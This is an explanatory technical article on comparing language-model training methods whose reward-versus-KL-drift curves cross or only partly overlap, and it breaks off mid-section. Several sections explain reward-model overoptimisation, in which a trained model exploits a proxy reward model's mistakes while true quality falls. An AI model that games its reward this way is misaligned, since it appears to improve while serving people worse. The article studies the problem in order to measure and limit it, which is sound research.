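# Comparing training methods whose trade-off curves cross or only partly overlap

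## What is a trade-off curve, and how can two of them fail to line up?

A trade-off curve shows the quality a training method reaches at each level of something researchers want to keep low. In work on training language models with human feedback, quality is usually measured by a reward score or a win rate, and the quantity to keep low is usually how far the model has moved from its starting point. Researchers compare methods by these curves because a score alone doesn't show how far the model moved to reach it. Two curves are easy to compare when they cover the same range and one is higher throughout. Often, though, one curve stops early or the two cross, and then the plot answers only some questions about how the methods compare.

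The starting point is called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions; for a language model, it is the probabilities the model gives to possible responses to a prompt. The reference policy is usually a model that has just been through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on examples of good answers. Further training then makes high-reward responses more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual objective for that stage: maximise the expected reward minus β times the drift from the reference policy. The developer chooses β, and a larger value keeps the model closer to the reference policy. Without the penalty, the model can start producing text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or give only a few high-scoring answers.

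Drift can also cause a model to lose older skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on new tasks and found that drift, measured only on the new task, predicted how much performance the models lost on unrelated benchmarks. In their language-model experiments, a quadratic function of drift accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

### Measuring drift

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a trained model p and a reference policy q, on one prompt, it is

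KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

where the sum runs over every possible response y, and a response to which the trained model gives zero probability adds nothing. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. In words: sample responses from the trained model, ask how many times likelier each one is now than under the reference policy, and average the logarithm of that ratio.

For a prompt with two possible answers, "yes" and "no", a reference policy might give each a probability of 0.5, and training might move the model to 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". The divergence is then 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16, about 0.37 nats. If the model becomes certain of "yes", the divergence rises to ln 2, about 0.69 nats. It would be much larger if the reference policy almost never produced "yes". With a reference probability of 0.01, the same certainty would give a divergence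 of ln 100, about 4.6 nats.

KL divergence is not a true distance, since swapping the two models changes the result. In the 0.9 example, swapping them gives 0.51. Trade-off curves normally put the trained model first, as above, although Shenfeld and colleagues put the base model first in their forgetting law. The drift at each token (a word or piece of a word) adds up over a response, so small shifts can produce a large total in a long answer. Because nobody can list every possible response, KL divergence is usually estimated. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, estimated it by sampling on 256 prompts. A point on a trade-off curve can therefore be somewhat off horizontally as well as vertically.

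### Measuring quality

The vertical axis is harder to measure because human judgements are slow and expensive. Developers therefore collect pairs of responses, ask people which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choice. The reward model's score is called the proxy reward. Training raises this score, and for a while true quality rises with it. With further training, the model starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes and true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

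One prompt from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, makes this concrete. They used best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The question was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With n at 10 the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a true score of 0.48. With n at 100 it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a true score of −0.34. (Single prompts are bumpy. By n = 30,000 the winner was an answer about potholes that scored 0.55, and a clean trend appears only in the average over many prompts.)

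Those true scores came from a large reward model with 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used it in place of human raters because they wanted far more measurements than they could afford to buy from people. This "gold" model compared pairs of responses and marked the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers collected 100,000 such comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model only to score the results, so they could measure the gold reward at every level of drift just by running the gold model. They shifted the scale so that the reference policy scores zero on average.

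Researchers still use this arrangement. Tang and colleagues had an 11-billion-parameter gold model relabel existing preference datasets, and reported how often each policy's answers beat those of a fixed opponent. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, averaged two gold models from different families and checked them against judges from another family, which agreed with the gold reward on about 85% to 86% of 444 test pairs. That check matters because gold reward is only assumed to measure true quality. If the gold model rewards something people would dislike, no curve drawn with it will show the problem. Gao and colleagues list the gap between labels and what people want among the limits of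 their work.

The curves also differ in whether they turn down. Gao and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both saw gold performance rise and then fall as drift grew. Wang and colleagues saw gold reward mostly level off while the proxy reward kept climbing, which they attributed to the drift penalty. A curve that ends on a plateau may show a method that has stopped improving, or one that would decline if pushed further.

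### Three ways to trace a curve

A single training run can produce a whole curve. The model drifts as training proceeds, so researchers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, and measure the drift and quality of each. Gao and colleagues traced their reinforcement-learning curves this way, and Wang and colleagues scored their policies every 10 steps of a 600-step run. This method relies on drift continuing to grow. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports a case in which KL divergence overshot and then came back down under the ordinary form of training. The path on the plot bent into a hook, along which the same run has two different qualities at the same drift.

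In a sweep, the researcher varies a setting across many runs, typically the strength of the drift penalty, and plots only the final model from each run. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses a sweep to compare a new algorithm with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, and smooths the points into two curves. The gaps between the curves appear to be mostly noise, so a gap between smoothed curves may not reflect a real difference between methods.

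The remaining option is to pool all the runs of a method and keep the best result on one axis at each value of the other, which gives the envelope. Shenfeld and colleagues did something close to this. They trained dozens of models under varied settings and plotted performance on the new task against performance on old ones. They then drew a Pareto frontier for reinforcement learning and another for supervised fine-tuning. A Pareto frontier is the line through the models that no other model beats on both axes. On a plot of quality against drift, it would hide overoptimisation, because it leaves out any model with more drift and lower quality than another. An envelope shows the decline because it keeps the best result at every drift level.

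The three sometimes give the same curve. When Gao and colleagues varied the drift penalty, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted, so a strong penalty had the same effect as stopping a run early. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to other training settings. It also held only for gold reward, because the proxy reward at a given drift was higher with a penalty.

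In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and two related methods, all of which skip the separate reward model and train directly on a fixed dataset of preferences. Such methods are called offline, while online methods train on responses sampled from the model as it changes. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold reward and plotted each method twice, once with only the final models from seven penalty strengths and once with four intermediate checkpoints from every run as well. Runs with a loose penalty did best about a quarter of the way through the data and then got worse as they drifted further, so the plot of final models alone misses their peaks.

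The best of many noisy runs is partly the luckiest, so pooling gives a method with thirty runs behind its envelope an advantage over an equally good method with three. Tang and colleagues pooled sweeps over several settings for their offline method but kept one fixed configuration for the online one, which should, if anything, have favored the offline method. In other comparisons, researchers may well give the extra tuning to the method they are proposing.

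### Four ways for two curves to meet or miss

A claim that one method is better than another should state the range over which it holds. Let A(k) and B(k) be the quality that two methods reach at level k of the quantity traded against it, such as drift from the starting model. Method A dominates method B on a range if A(k) is at least as high as B(k) everywhere in that range, and higher somewhere. In an early example, the 2023 DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO's trade-off "strictly dominates" that of PPO. Their experiment on generating positive film reviews had 22 runs over several methods, with an evaluation every 100 steps, and it can support the claim only at the drift levels those runs reached.

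The invented figures below give gold reward at five levels of drift. Method A has the same three runs in every case, while method B's runs change. A dash means there is no run at that level of drift.

| Runs | 2 nats | 4 nats | 8 nats | 16 nats | 32 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, in every case | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Method B, case 1: same range, no crossing | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | – | – |
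| Method B, case 2: same range, crossing | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Method B, case 3: partly shared range | – | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.75 | – |
| Method B, case 4: no shared range | – | – | – | 0.70 | 0.55 |

In Case 1, method A is ahead at every measured drift from 2 to 8 nats, so it dominates on that range as long as the curves don't cross between the measured points. Both methods are still improving at 8 nats, and we can't tell from the table whether B would overtake A at higher drift.

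In case 2, A leads at 2 and 4 nats of drift and B leads at 8, so the curves cross somewhere between 4 and 8 nats. Neither method dominates over the full range, and the choice between them depends on how much drift the user intends to accept.

In case 3, the curves share a range of 4 to 8 nats, and A is ahead there. But the highest value in the comparison is B's 0.75, at a drift where A has no run, so we can't tell whether A would have reached 0.75 at 16 nats or started to fall. This pattern is common because methods accumulate drift at very different rates. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports far more drift for PPO than for best-of-n sampling.

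When the two curves share no range of drift, as in case 4, no one has observed both methods at the same drift. B's best run beats A's best run, 0.70 to 0.60, but we don't know which method is better at any particular drift.

A user might bring two questions to the plot. A developer who has to stay close to the reference policy, perhaps to protect older skills, needs to know which method is better at a given drift. One who can check true quality and stop wherever it is best will care instead about which method reaches the higher peak. In case 1, the observed runs favour A on both questions. In case 3, they favour A at every shared drift, but B has the highest quality seen so far. A's last run is its best, so its peak may lie at a higher drift than any observed for A.

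Tang and colleagues report separately how their methods compare at the same drift and at their peaks. Their online method generally did better than the offline one at the same drift, and its peak was higher on all four datasets, though by a smaller margin on two of them. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n sampling gained far more gold reward per nat than reinforcement learning did, but reinforcement learning reached the higher gold peak.

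## Why do some methods cover only part of the range?

In case 3 of the invented figures, method A's runs end at 8 nats of drift, while method B's continue to 16 and score 0.75 there. How the two methods compare at 16 nats depends on why A's runs stop at 8. If A can't in practice drift that far, B is the only option at 16 nats, and a developer who accepts that much drift should use it. If A can drift further but nobody ran it there, its quality at 16 nats is unknown. If someone did run A to 16 nats but left those runs off the plot because the model began to produce nonsense, A is worse than B there, at least with those settings.

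The three situations look the same on a plot. To tell them apart, a reader has to know how the method works and which runs the researchers did.

### Best-of-n sampling runs out of samples

Best-of-n sampling is the clearest case of a method that can't go further. Researchers usually place its points on the drift axis with a formula instead of a measurement, as Gao and colleagues did:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

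We can derive the formula by ranking all possible responses by proxy reward and giving each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draw from the reference policy is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale, so its probability density is 1 throughout. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. This is also the ratio of the two densities, or how many times likelier selection has made a response at that percentile. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that best-of-n picks. The logarithm is ln n + (n − 1)·ln u, and ln u averages −1/n over those responses, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

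| Samples per prompt (n) | Drift by the formula |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats |
| 100 | 3.6 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats |
| 8.9 million | 15 nats |
| 1.4 × 10²² | 50 nats |

Once n is large, each further nat of divergence requires about 2.7 times as many samples. Gao and colleagues first sampled up to n = 1,000 and later up to 60,000, so they needed sixty times as many samples to gain about four more nats. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. In their runs without a drift penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

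*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence, which can be far lower. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With ten draws, the chance of missing the better output is 1 in 1,024, so the selected output is already close to certain. The true divergence is then almost at the 0.69 nats of the earlier yes-or-no example, and more draws cannot raise it above that. The formula gives 1.4 nats at n = 10 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. It overestimates the divergence here because the percentile argument treats responses as a continuum, while in this model a single response takes up half the scale.

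Beirami and colleagues also show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws from the reference policy are identical. For this bound to guarantee an error under 0.1 nats, that probability must be below about one in 20 million at n = 1,000 and about one in 70 billion at n = 60,000. Long free-form answers may well meet that standard, but short factual answers usually won't, and neither will a model that gives the same reply most of the time.

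One proposed estimate uses the reference probability of the response actually chosen. It never exceeds the value from the old formula, and is conjectured to still be an overestimate on average. The conjecture is unproven, but tens of thousands of random numerical trials are consistent with it.

The correction moves best-of-n's points to the left on a trade-off plot, so the real curve is even shorter than the published one. It also means that reaching 50 nats takes at least 1.4 × 10²² samples. On some prompts, the divergence also has a hard ceiling, because with enough draws best-of-n returns the top-scoring response every time. If that response has a reference probability of 0.01, the ceiling is the 4.6 nats calculated earlier.

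There is no best-of-n policy at 50 nats, so it makes no sense to ask how good one would be. At 12 or 15 nats the obstacle is the budget, and a researcher with enough money or a cheaper variant of the method could add points, but few have much reason to. Beirami and colleagues show that the chosen response beats an ordinary one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the reward used for selection. At n = 1,000 that limit is 99.9%, so almost nothing is left to gain on that measure.

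### Offline methods stop where their settings leave them

People sometimes say that offline methods never reach high divergence. This describes many published curves, but nothing in the methods guarantees it.

The three best-known offline methods are DPO, IPO (identity preference optimisation) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). All of them train on pairs of responses, a winner w and a loser l, and all of them work on one quantity, which can be called the margin:

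m = ln( p(w) / q(w) ) − ln( p(l) / q(l) )

As before, p is the model in training and q is the reference policy. The margin starts at zero and grows as training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. The methods differ in the loss they compute from this margin. In these losses, β is again the strength of the drift penalty.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Effect once m reaches 1/β |
|---|---|---|
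| DPO | ln(1 + e^(−βm)) | keeps raising the margin, more and more weakly |
| IPO | (βm − 1)² | pulls the margin back to 1/β |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βm) | stops |

With β at 1, IPO's target margin is 1, which makes the odds of winner over loser about 2.7 times those of the reference policy. With β at 0.1, the target is 10 and the odds are about 22,000 times the reference policy's. So β roughly sets the margin a run moves toward, and the form of the loss determines what happens if the run reaches it. The number of steps and the learning rate determine how close the run gets before the researcher stops it. DPO limits the margin least of the three methods, because its loss on a pair with a clear winner keeps falling however large the margin grows. When raters disagree about a pair, DPO also has a finite target.

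Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, tested this with six losses, including these three. They swept β for each loss, trained every model for 20,000 steps at one of two learning rates, and measured drift and quality every 2,000 steps. For DPO, a β of 0.01 easily led to large drift and worse answers, while a β of 100 kept the model so close to its starting point that it had trouble reaching its best quality. IPO's loss led to less drift than DPO's at high β, but the losses barely differed at low β.

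All six losses peaked at about the same height and divergence, but they needed different values of β to get there. A researcher who gave every method the same narrow set of β values would have drawn curves of different lengths and might have blamed the methods. The plots pool the two learning rates, so they don't show the effect of learning rate alone.

The 2024 study of overoptimisation by Rafailov and colleagues also supports this. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven penalty strengths, which makes 63 combinations. Every run used the same peak learning rate and made one pass through 92,000 preference pairs in batches of 128, or about 720 updates.

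IPO generally ended with less drift than DPO at the same β. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger ones under the same penalties, performed poorly, and began to overoptimise almost immediately. Two runs with the same β can therefore end with very different amounts of drift, so comparing runs at equal β usually doesn't hold drift equal. Drift also rose almost continuously during training, so a second pass through the data would probably have extended many of these curves to higher drift.

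The largest IPO model showed little or no overoptimisation. The IPO loss may be better at preventing it, or the model may just have drifted too little for it to appear. The runs can't separate these two explanations.

### Why the offline penalty holds so loosely

Offline methods can drift far because their penalty applies only to responses in the dataset. Tang and colleagues show this by expanding the loss for small margins. One term favours the preferred responses, and another penalises the squared margin, averaged over pairs in the dataset. The true KL penalty affects the model in the same way, but is averaged over pairs sampled from the current model. The two penalties therefore act alike while the model mostly writes responses like those in the dataset. Once the model moves probability to other responses, the offline penalty does little to limit its drift.

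Rafailov and colleagues give a small example with three possible responses. The dataset contains two contradictory judgements, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. Nobody has rated the third. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two responses are equally likely, whether they have half the probability each or almost none. If the reference policy produces the third response once in a thousand tries, a model that gives that response nearly all the probability has drifted about 6.9 nats from it, yet has the same loss as a model that hasn't moved.

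They also trained a small network on an artificial decision tree, using a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths that weren't in the data. For DPO, the amounts varied a good deal between runs, as one would expect if the loss doesn't determine them.

Tang and colleagues found the same loose connection between the penalty on the data and the KL divergence on real text, in a summarisation experiment with IPO's loss. Even in the region where the two rose and fell together, the penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the divergence from about 0.3 to 32 nats. The connection was looser still at low β. Best-of-n sampling would need at least 200 trillion samples per prompt to reach 32 nats, so the offline method produced a divergence far beyond what best-of-n can reach in practice.

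When an offline curve ends early, the first thing to check is the sweep. If the lowest β was still fairly high, or training stopped after one short pass, the empty part of the plot is probably unexplored, and a few more runs could fill it.

### A drift penalty can shorten PPO's curve too

Online methods also cover only the low-divergence part of the range when the penalty is strong. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty for PPO, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. Divergence rose steadily during training but levelled off under the stronger penalties. Because gold reward depended only on divergence, a heavily penalised run covered just the first part of the curve that an unpenalised run covered in full.

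If changing the penalty always moved PPO smoothly along its curve, a run with a weaker penalty would supply the missing part of a short curve. Tang and colleagues' plots show a similar pattern for offline training, where DPO's points for different values of β join up without visible breaks.

But Gao and colleagues mostly used default settings for PPO, so their caveat about other training settings matters here. PPO limits how far each update can move the model from a recent version of itself, which also slows its drift from the reference policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty on drift, and they didn't know why. So a setting that slows drift may change the height of the curve as well as its length, and a run slowed in one way may not continue along the curve of a run slowed in another.

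### Some runs go further and fail

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) for training language models to adjust a loudspeaker. When a user asks for a "warmer" sound, for example, the model must answer with two numbers in square brackets, each between −6 and 6. Any other kind of answer is useless. GRPO is an online method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. Malformed answers received the lowest possible reward. The base models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the test prompts covered a topic absent from training.

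The table gives the share of answers in the correct format.

| Penalty β | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

The smaller DPO model's behaviour is consistent with a method that breaks down as the model moves away from its starting point. Its success rate falls from 98% to 81% to 47% as the penalty weakens. Stylianou and colleagues attribute this to DPO not supervising where probability moves during training. DPO can lower the winning response's probability as long as the losing response's falls faster, and the lost probability can move to other text, including malformed text. GRPO samples such text during training and penalises it.

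With β at zero, the DPO loss equals ln 2 for every model, so training cannot reduce it, and the zeros in that row of the table may be the scores of untrained models. The larger DPO model does worse at β = 1.0 than at 0.5. Stylianou and colleagues suggest that too strong a penalty can keep a model from learning the format, in which case this model did worse because it changed too little during training. They report no KL divergence for these runs, so none of them can be plotted on a drift axis.

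The starting point also matters. After GRPO training, applying DPO at β = 1.0 left the larger model with perfect format in four of five configurations and 78% correct format in the fifth. The same β had given 10% when DPO started from the untrained base model. The smaller model's results after GRPO varied more, from 73% to 100%. The breakdown therefore depends on the starting model and the data, and doesn't show that DPO always fails when the penalty is weak.

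Whether readers learn of failed runs depends on how researchers treat them. Stylianou and colleagues gave malformed answers a quality of zero, so failures lower the averages. If they had scored only the valid answers, or left out the runs that collapsed, DPO's results would have stopped before the weaker penalties, and readers might have thought nobody had tried them.

### Short curves when the cost is something else

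Plots that measure something other than drift can also have empty regions. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) plots accuracy against efficiency for models that call outside tools, such as a Python interpreter or a search engine. The efficiency score is highest when a model makes no more calls than the fewest used in any successful attempt so far, and it falls exponentially with each extra call.

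Each method's curve runs through its training checkpoints. One baseline, OTC-GRPO, rewards both correct answers and fewer tool calls, and it stayed largely at the efficient end throughout training. ToRL-GRPO, which rewards accuracy alone, became more accurate but much less efficient. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter OTC-GRPO model answered 81.0% correctly with an average of 1.5 tool calls, while the ToRL-GRPO model answered 82.2% correctly with an average of 2.2.

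OTC-GRPO's reward probably kept it out of the less efficient region, and a smaller penalty on tool calls would probably have let it cover more of the range. Nothing in these results suggests that it couldn't reach that region. Li and colleagues did vary the weights for their own method, using a smaller model on the same problems. When they raised the weight on efficiency from 0.2 to 0.8, the average number of calls fell from 1.1 to 0.6 and accuracy fell from 78.7% to 71.5%.

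A sweep over weights can still leave a gap, because training on a fixed weighted sum of two rewards finds only some of the best compromises, as Li and colleagues point out. Suppose three models score 0.9 and 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and 0.1 and 0.9 on accuracy and efficiency. None of them beats another on both measures. With equal weights, the balanced model gets a weighted sum of 0.45 and the other two get 0.5. With any other weights, the balanced model still gets 0.45 and one of the others gets more than 0.5. Training that finds the best weighted sum will therefore never produce the balanced model, however many weights a researcher tries, and the middle of the curve will stay empty.

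## Does the overlap depend on what is put on the horizontal axis?

Researchers can plot the same runs against training steps, compute or proxy reward instead of KL divergence. This leaves the comparison unchanged if the new quantity relates to KL divergence in the same way for both methods. If it doesn't, a crossing can appear or disappear, or two curves that overlapped can separate.

### When a new axis changes the order

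Gao and colleagues treat KL divergence as a squared distance, so they write their equations in terms of its square root and draw their plots on a square-root scale. Taking the square root moves a run at 4 nats to 2 and a run at 16 nats to 4, whichever method produced it. Two runs with equal KL divergence still share a horizontal position, and their heights don't change, so every crossing and every gap in coverage remains. The same is true of any function that always increases, provided both methods use the same one.

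Rescaling the horizontal axis can change which method is better on average, even though it doesn't change which method leads at any given point. Suppose method A leads by 0.3 from 0 to 4 nats of KL and method B leads by 0.2 from 4 to 16 nats. Averaged over KL, B is ahead by 0.075, because its lead covers three-quarters of the range. Averaged over the square root of KL, A is ahead by 0.05, because each lead covers half the range.

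Replacing drift on the horizontal axis with a quantity that relates to drift differently for each method can change which method is ahead. The table below shows case 1 of the invented figures, where A is ahead at every measured drift, and adds the GPU-hours each run needed.

| Drift | A: quality | A: GPU-hours | B: quality | B: GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 0.30 | 20 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 4 nats | 0.50 | 40 | 0.35 | 20 |
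| 8 nats | 0.60 | 80 | 0.50 | 80 |

At 20 GPU-hours B leads 0.35 to 0.30, and at 80 GPU-hours A leads 0.60 to 0.50. The curves therefore cross when plotted against GPU-hours, although the curves for the same runs do not cross when plotted against drift. If A had needed ten times as many hours, the two curves would share no range of GPU-hours.

Let a(k) and b(k) be the hours that A and B need to reach drift k. At x hours, a plot against hours compares A at the drift where a(k) = x with B at the drift where b(k) = x. If a and b are the same increasing function, those two drifts are equal, and the plot compares the same runs as the KL plot. Otherwise, it pairs different runs.

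### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n on two axes

Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, with either drift or proxy reward on the horizontal axis. When the axis is KL drift, reinforcement learning needs far more drift than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimise. Much of its curve therefore lies at drifts that best-of-n can't practically reach.

With proxy reward on the horizontal axis, the curves look much more alike. Reinforcement learning starts out behind, since it needs a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it then peaks higher. (They cut the reinforcement-learning curves off at a proxy reward of 1.6 to keep the plot readable, so the end of those curves doesn't mark a limit of the method.)

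Their experiments with a drift penalty better isolate the effect of the axis, because every run uses PPO. Runs with and without the penalty shared one gold-reward curve on the KL axis, but the penalised runs reached any given proxy reward with less drift. Before gold reward peaks, less drift means less gold reward, so the penalised run looks worse on the proxy axis. After the peak, less drift means more gold reward, so it looks better. If both findings hold exactly, and the penalised run gets past the peak, the single curve on the KL axis becomes two crossing curves on the proxy axis.

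Plotting against proxy reward suits a developer who can see that reward during training and wants to know how much true quality to expect at a given score. It doesn't help a developer who is worried about the model losing older skills. Drift may be worth limiting for its own sake, but nobody has that reason to keep proxy reward low.

### Is KL divergence a fair common budget?

Gao and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't use KL divergence to compare how much optimisation different methods have done. It gave clean trends within a single method, but it increased at very different rates across methods.

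They also argue that a policy can change in ways that don't affect reward, which increases KL divergence without improving quality. Suppose the reference policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and after training the model always opens with "Sure". That adds 0.69 nats without making the answers any better. Ten such independent habits would add 6.9 nats, which is more than the formula gives for best-of-n with 1,000 samples.

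A small, targeted change can matter a great deal while adding little to average drift. Suppose a model learns to always give a particular answer on one prompt in a thousand, where the reference policy gave that answer 1% of the time. Drift on those prompts is 4.6 nats, but the average over all prompts rises by less than 0.005 nats.

Tang and colleagues nevertheless used KL divergence from the reference policy as the common budget for their online and offline methods. Online training tends to need more compute, because the model has to generate responses and the researchers have to train a separate reward model. They chose not to compare the methods mainly by compute, and wanted a budget that would apply to every algorithm and setting. KL divergence does, because researchers can estimate it the same way whichever method produced the model.

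These two positions conflict less than they seem to. The objection holds when KL divergence is used to measure how hard a method has optimised. But if a developer wants to limit drift because drift does damage, it doesn't matter whether the drift was useful. If ten pointless habits harm older skills as much as ten useful ones, a method that picks up pointless habits is worse and should look worse on the KL plot.

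The best evidence that drift does this kind of damage, regardless of method, comes from Shenfeld and colleagues. Besides their language-model experiments, they trained a small network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, accepting any digit of the correct parity as an answer. They then measured how much it had forgotten about classifying pictures of clothing. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning fell on the same curve of forgetting against drift, and a quadratic function of drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. None of their measures of weight change accounted for more than 58%.

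They also worked out which correct labels would require the least drift. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, although fine-tuning on arbitrary correct labels had caused more. In that experiment, the training method affected forgetting only through the drift it caused. The fit was looser for language models, at the 71% mentioned earlier, which they attribute to noisy measurements. They don't know why drift on a new task disrupts old skills, and they haven't tested the relationship on the largest models.

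In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found a case that fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding less well. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on science questions with supervised fine-tuning, then continued with reinforcement learning. The final model kept more of its older abilities than the supervised one, even though it had drifted further from the original. They tested this on a single model and measured drift on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. The result shows that less drift needn't mean less forgetting under every measure of drift, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding.

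The choice of prompts used to measure drift also matters in continual learning. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports severe forgetting across reinforcement-learning methods when models that handle images and text learn a series of tasks. The usual penalty limits drift on the current task, but the theoretical bound on how much performance can fall depends on drift on the earlier tasks, which can be quite different.

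A developer who wants to protect a particular skill should measure drift on prompts that use it. This may not be enough for a general-purpose model because, as Shenfeld and colleagues point out, there are too many older tasks to measure.

### KL divergence can mean several different numbers

Two papers can use the axis label "KL divergence" for different quantities. For example, the direction of the divergence may differ. In the invented example below, the reference policy gives two common responses and one rare one. Model X almost stops giving one of the common responses, and model Y often gives the rare one.

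| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | KL, trained model first | KL, reference policy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | – | – |
| Model X | 98.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.68 nats | 2.73 nats |
| Model Y | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.61 nats | 0.64 nats |

Model Y has drifted further than model X when the divergence is computed with the trained model first, but less far when the reference policy comes first. Switching direction would swap their order on the horizontal axis and could reverse a conclusion about which method does better relative to its drift.

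It is unclear how often this happens in practice. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well, at 96% with the original model first and 93% with the trained model first. Direction probably matters more when the methods spread probability in different ways. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as minimising opposite directions of the divergence between the model and an ideal policy. In simulations with bell curves, supervised fine-tuning could forget less when the starting policy had a single peak, while reinforcement learning forgot less when it had several.

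Readers can't always tell from a paper's formula which direction of the divergence was used. The formula in Tang and colleagues' paper has the ratio upside down, which would make the divergence negative. This is presumably a misprint. The formula averages over the trained model's responses, so they most likely put the trained model first.

Length causes a similar problem, because some researchers divide a response's total drift by its number of tokens. If both methods produce answers of the same length, this only rescales the axis. If the lengths differ, it can change which method has drifted less. For example, if A drifts 10 nats over 100 tokens and B drifts 16 nats over 200, A has drifted less per response but more per token (0.10 nats against 0.08). Training often changes length. Gao and colleagues mention other experiments in which optimised policies produced very long answers even when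 a short one would have been better.

Training steps are easier to record than drift, but runs can drift by different amounts per step. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a 6-billion-parameter policy drifted less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one over the same number of steps. Under a strong penalty, drift levels off while training continues, so a long plateau on a plot against steps becomes a cluster of points at one drift value on a plot against KL. Best-of-n has no training steps, so it can't appear on a plot against steps.

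Best-of-n could be included in the comparison again if the horizontal axis were compute. However, best-of-n uses its compute on every answer, while a trained model uses most of its compute once, in training. The position of best-of-n on the axis therefore depends on how many answers the developer expects to generate.

Changing the horizontal axis from batches to GPU time may hardly matter when the methods are similar. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) timed their online method, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR), against several others. DAR took 12.5 minutes of GPU time per batch, GRPO took 12.9 and PPO took 14.1. The change would stretch GRPO's curve by about 3% relative to DAR's, and PPO's by about 13%.

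### When one method has its own axis

He and colleagues also plot reward against drift, and there the choice of axis may matter a good deal. DAR has two drift penalties. One is for moving away from the reference policy, and the other is for moving away from the current policy, which is the model that generated the latest batch of responses. If p is the model in training, q the reference policy and c the current policy, the total penalty is

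β · [ α · KL(p ‖ q) + (1 − α) · KL(p ‖ c) ]

where α sets the balance between the two. They varied β for each method and concluded that DAR "consistently dominates" the other online methods on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness.

For DAR, however, the horizontal axis is the "α-interpolated" KL, with α at 0.1. The paper doesn't explicitly state what the axis is for the other methods, but it contrasts DAR's moving target with a "fixed initialization", which suggests that the other methods are plotted by their ordinary drift from the reference policy.

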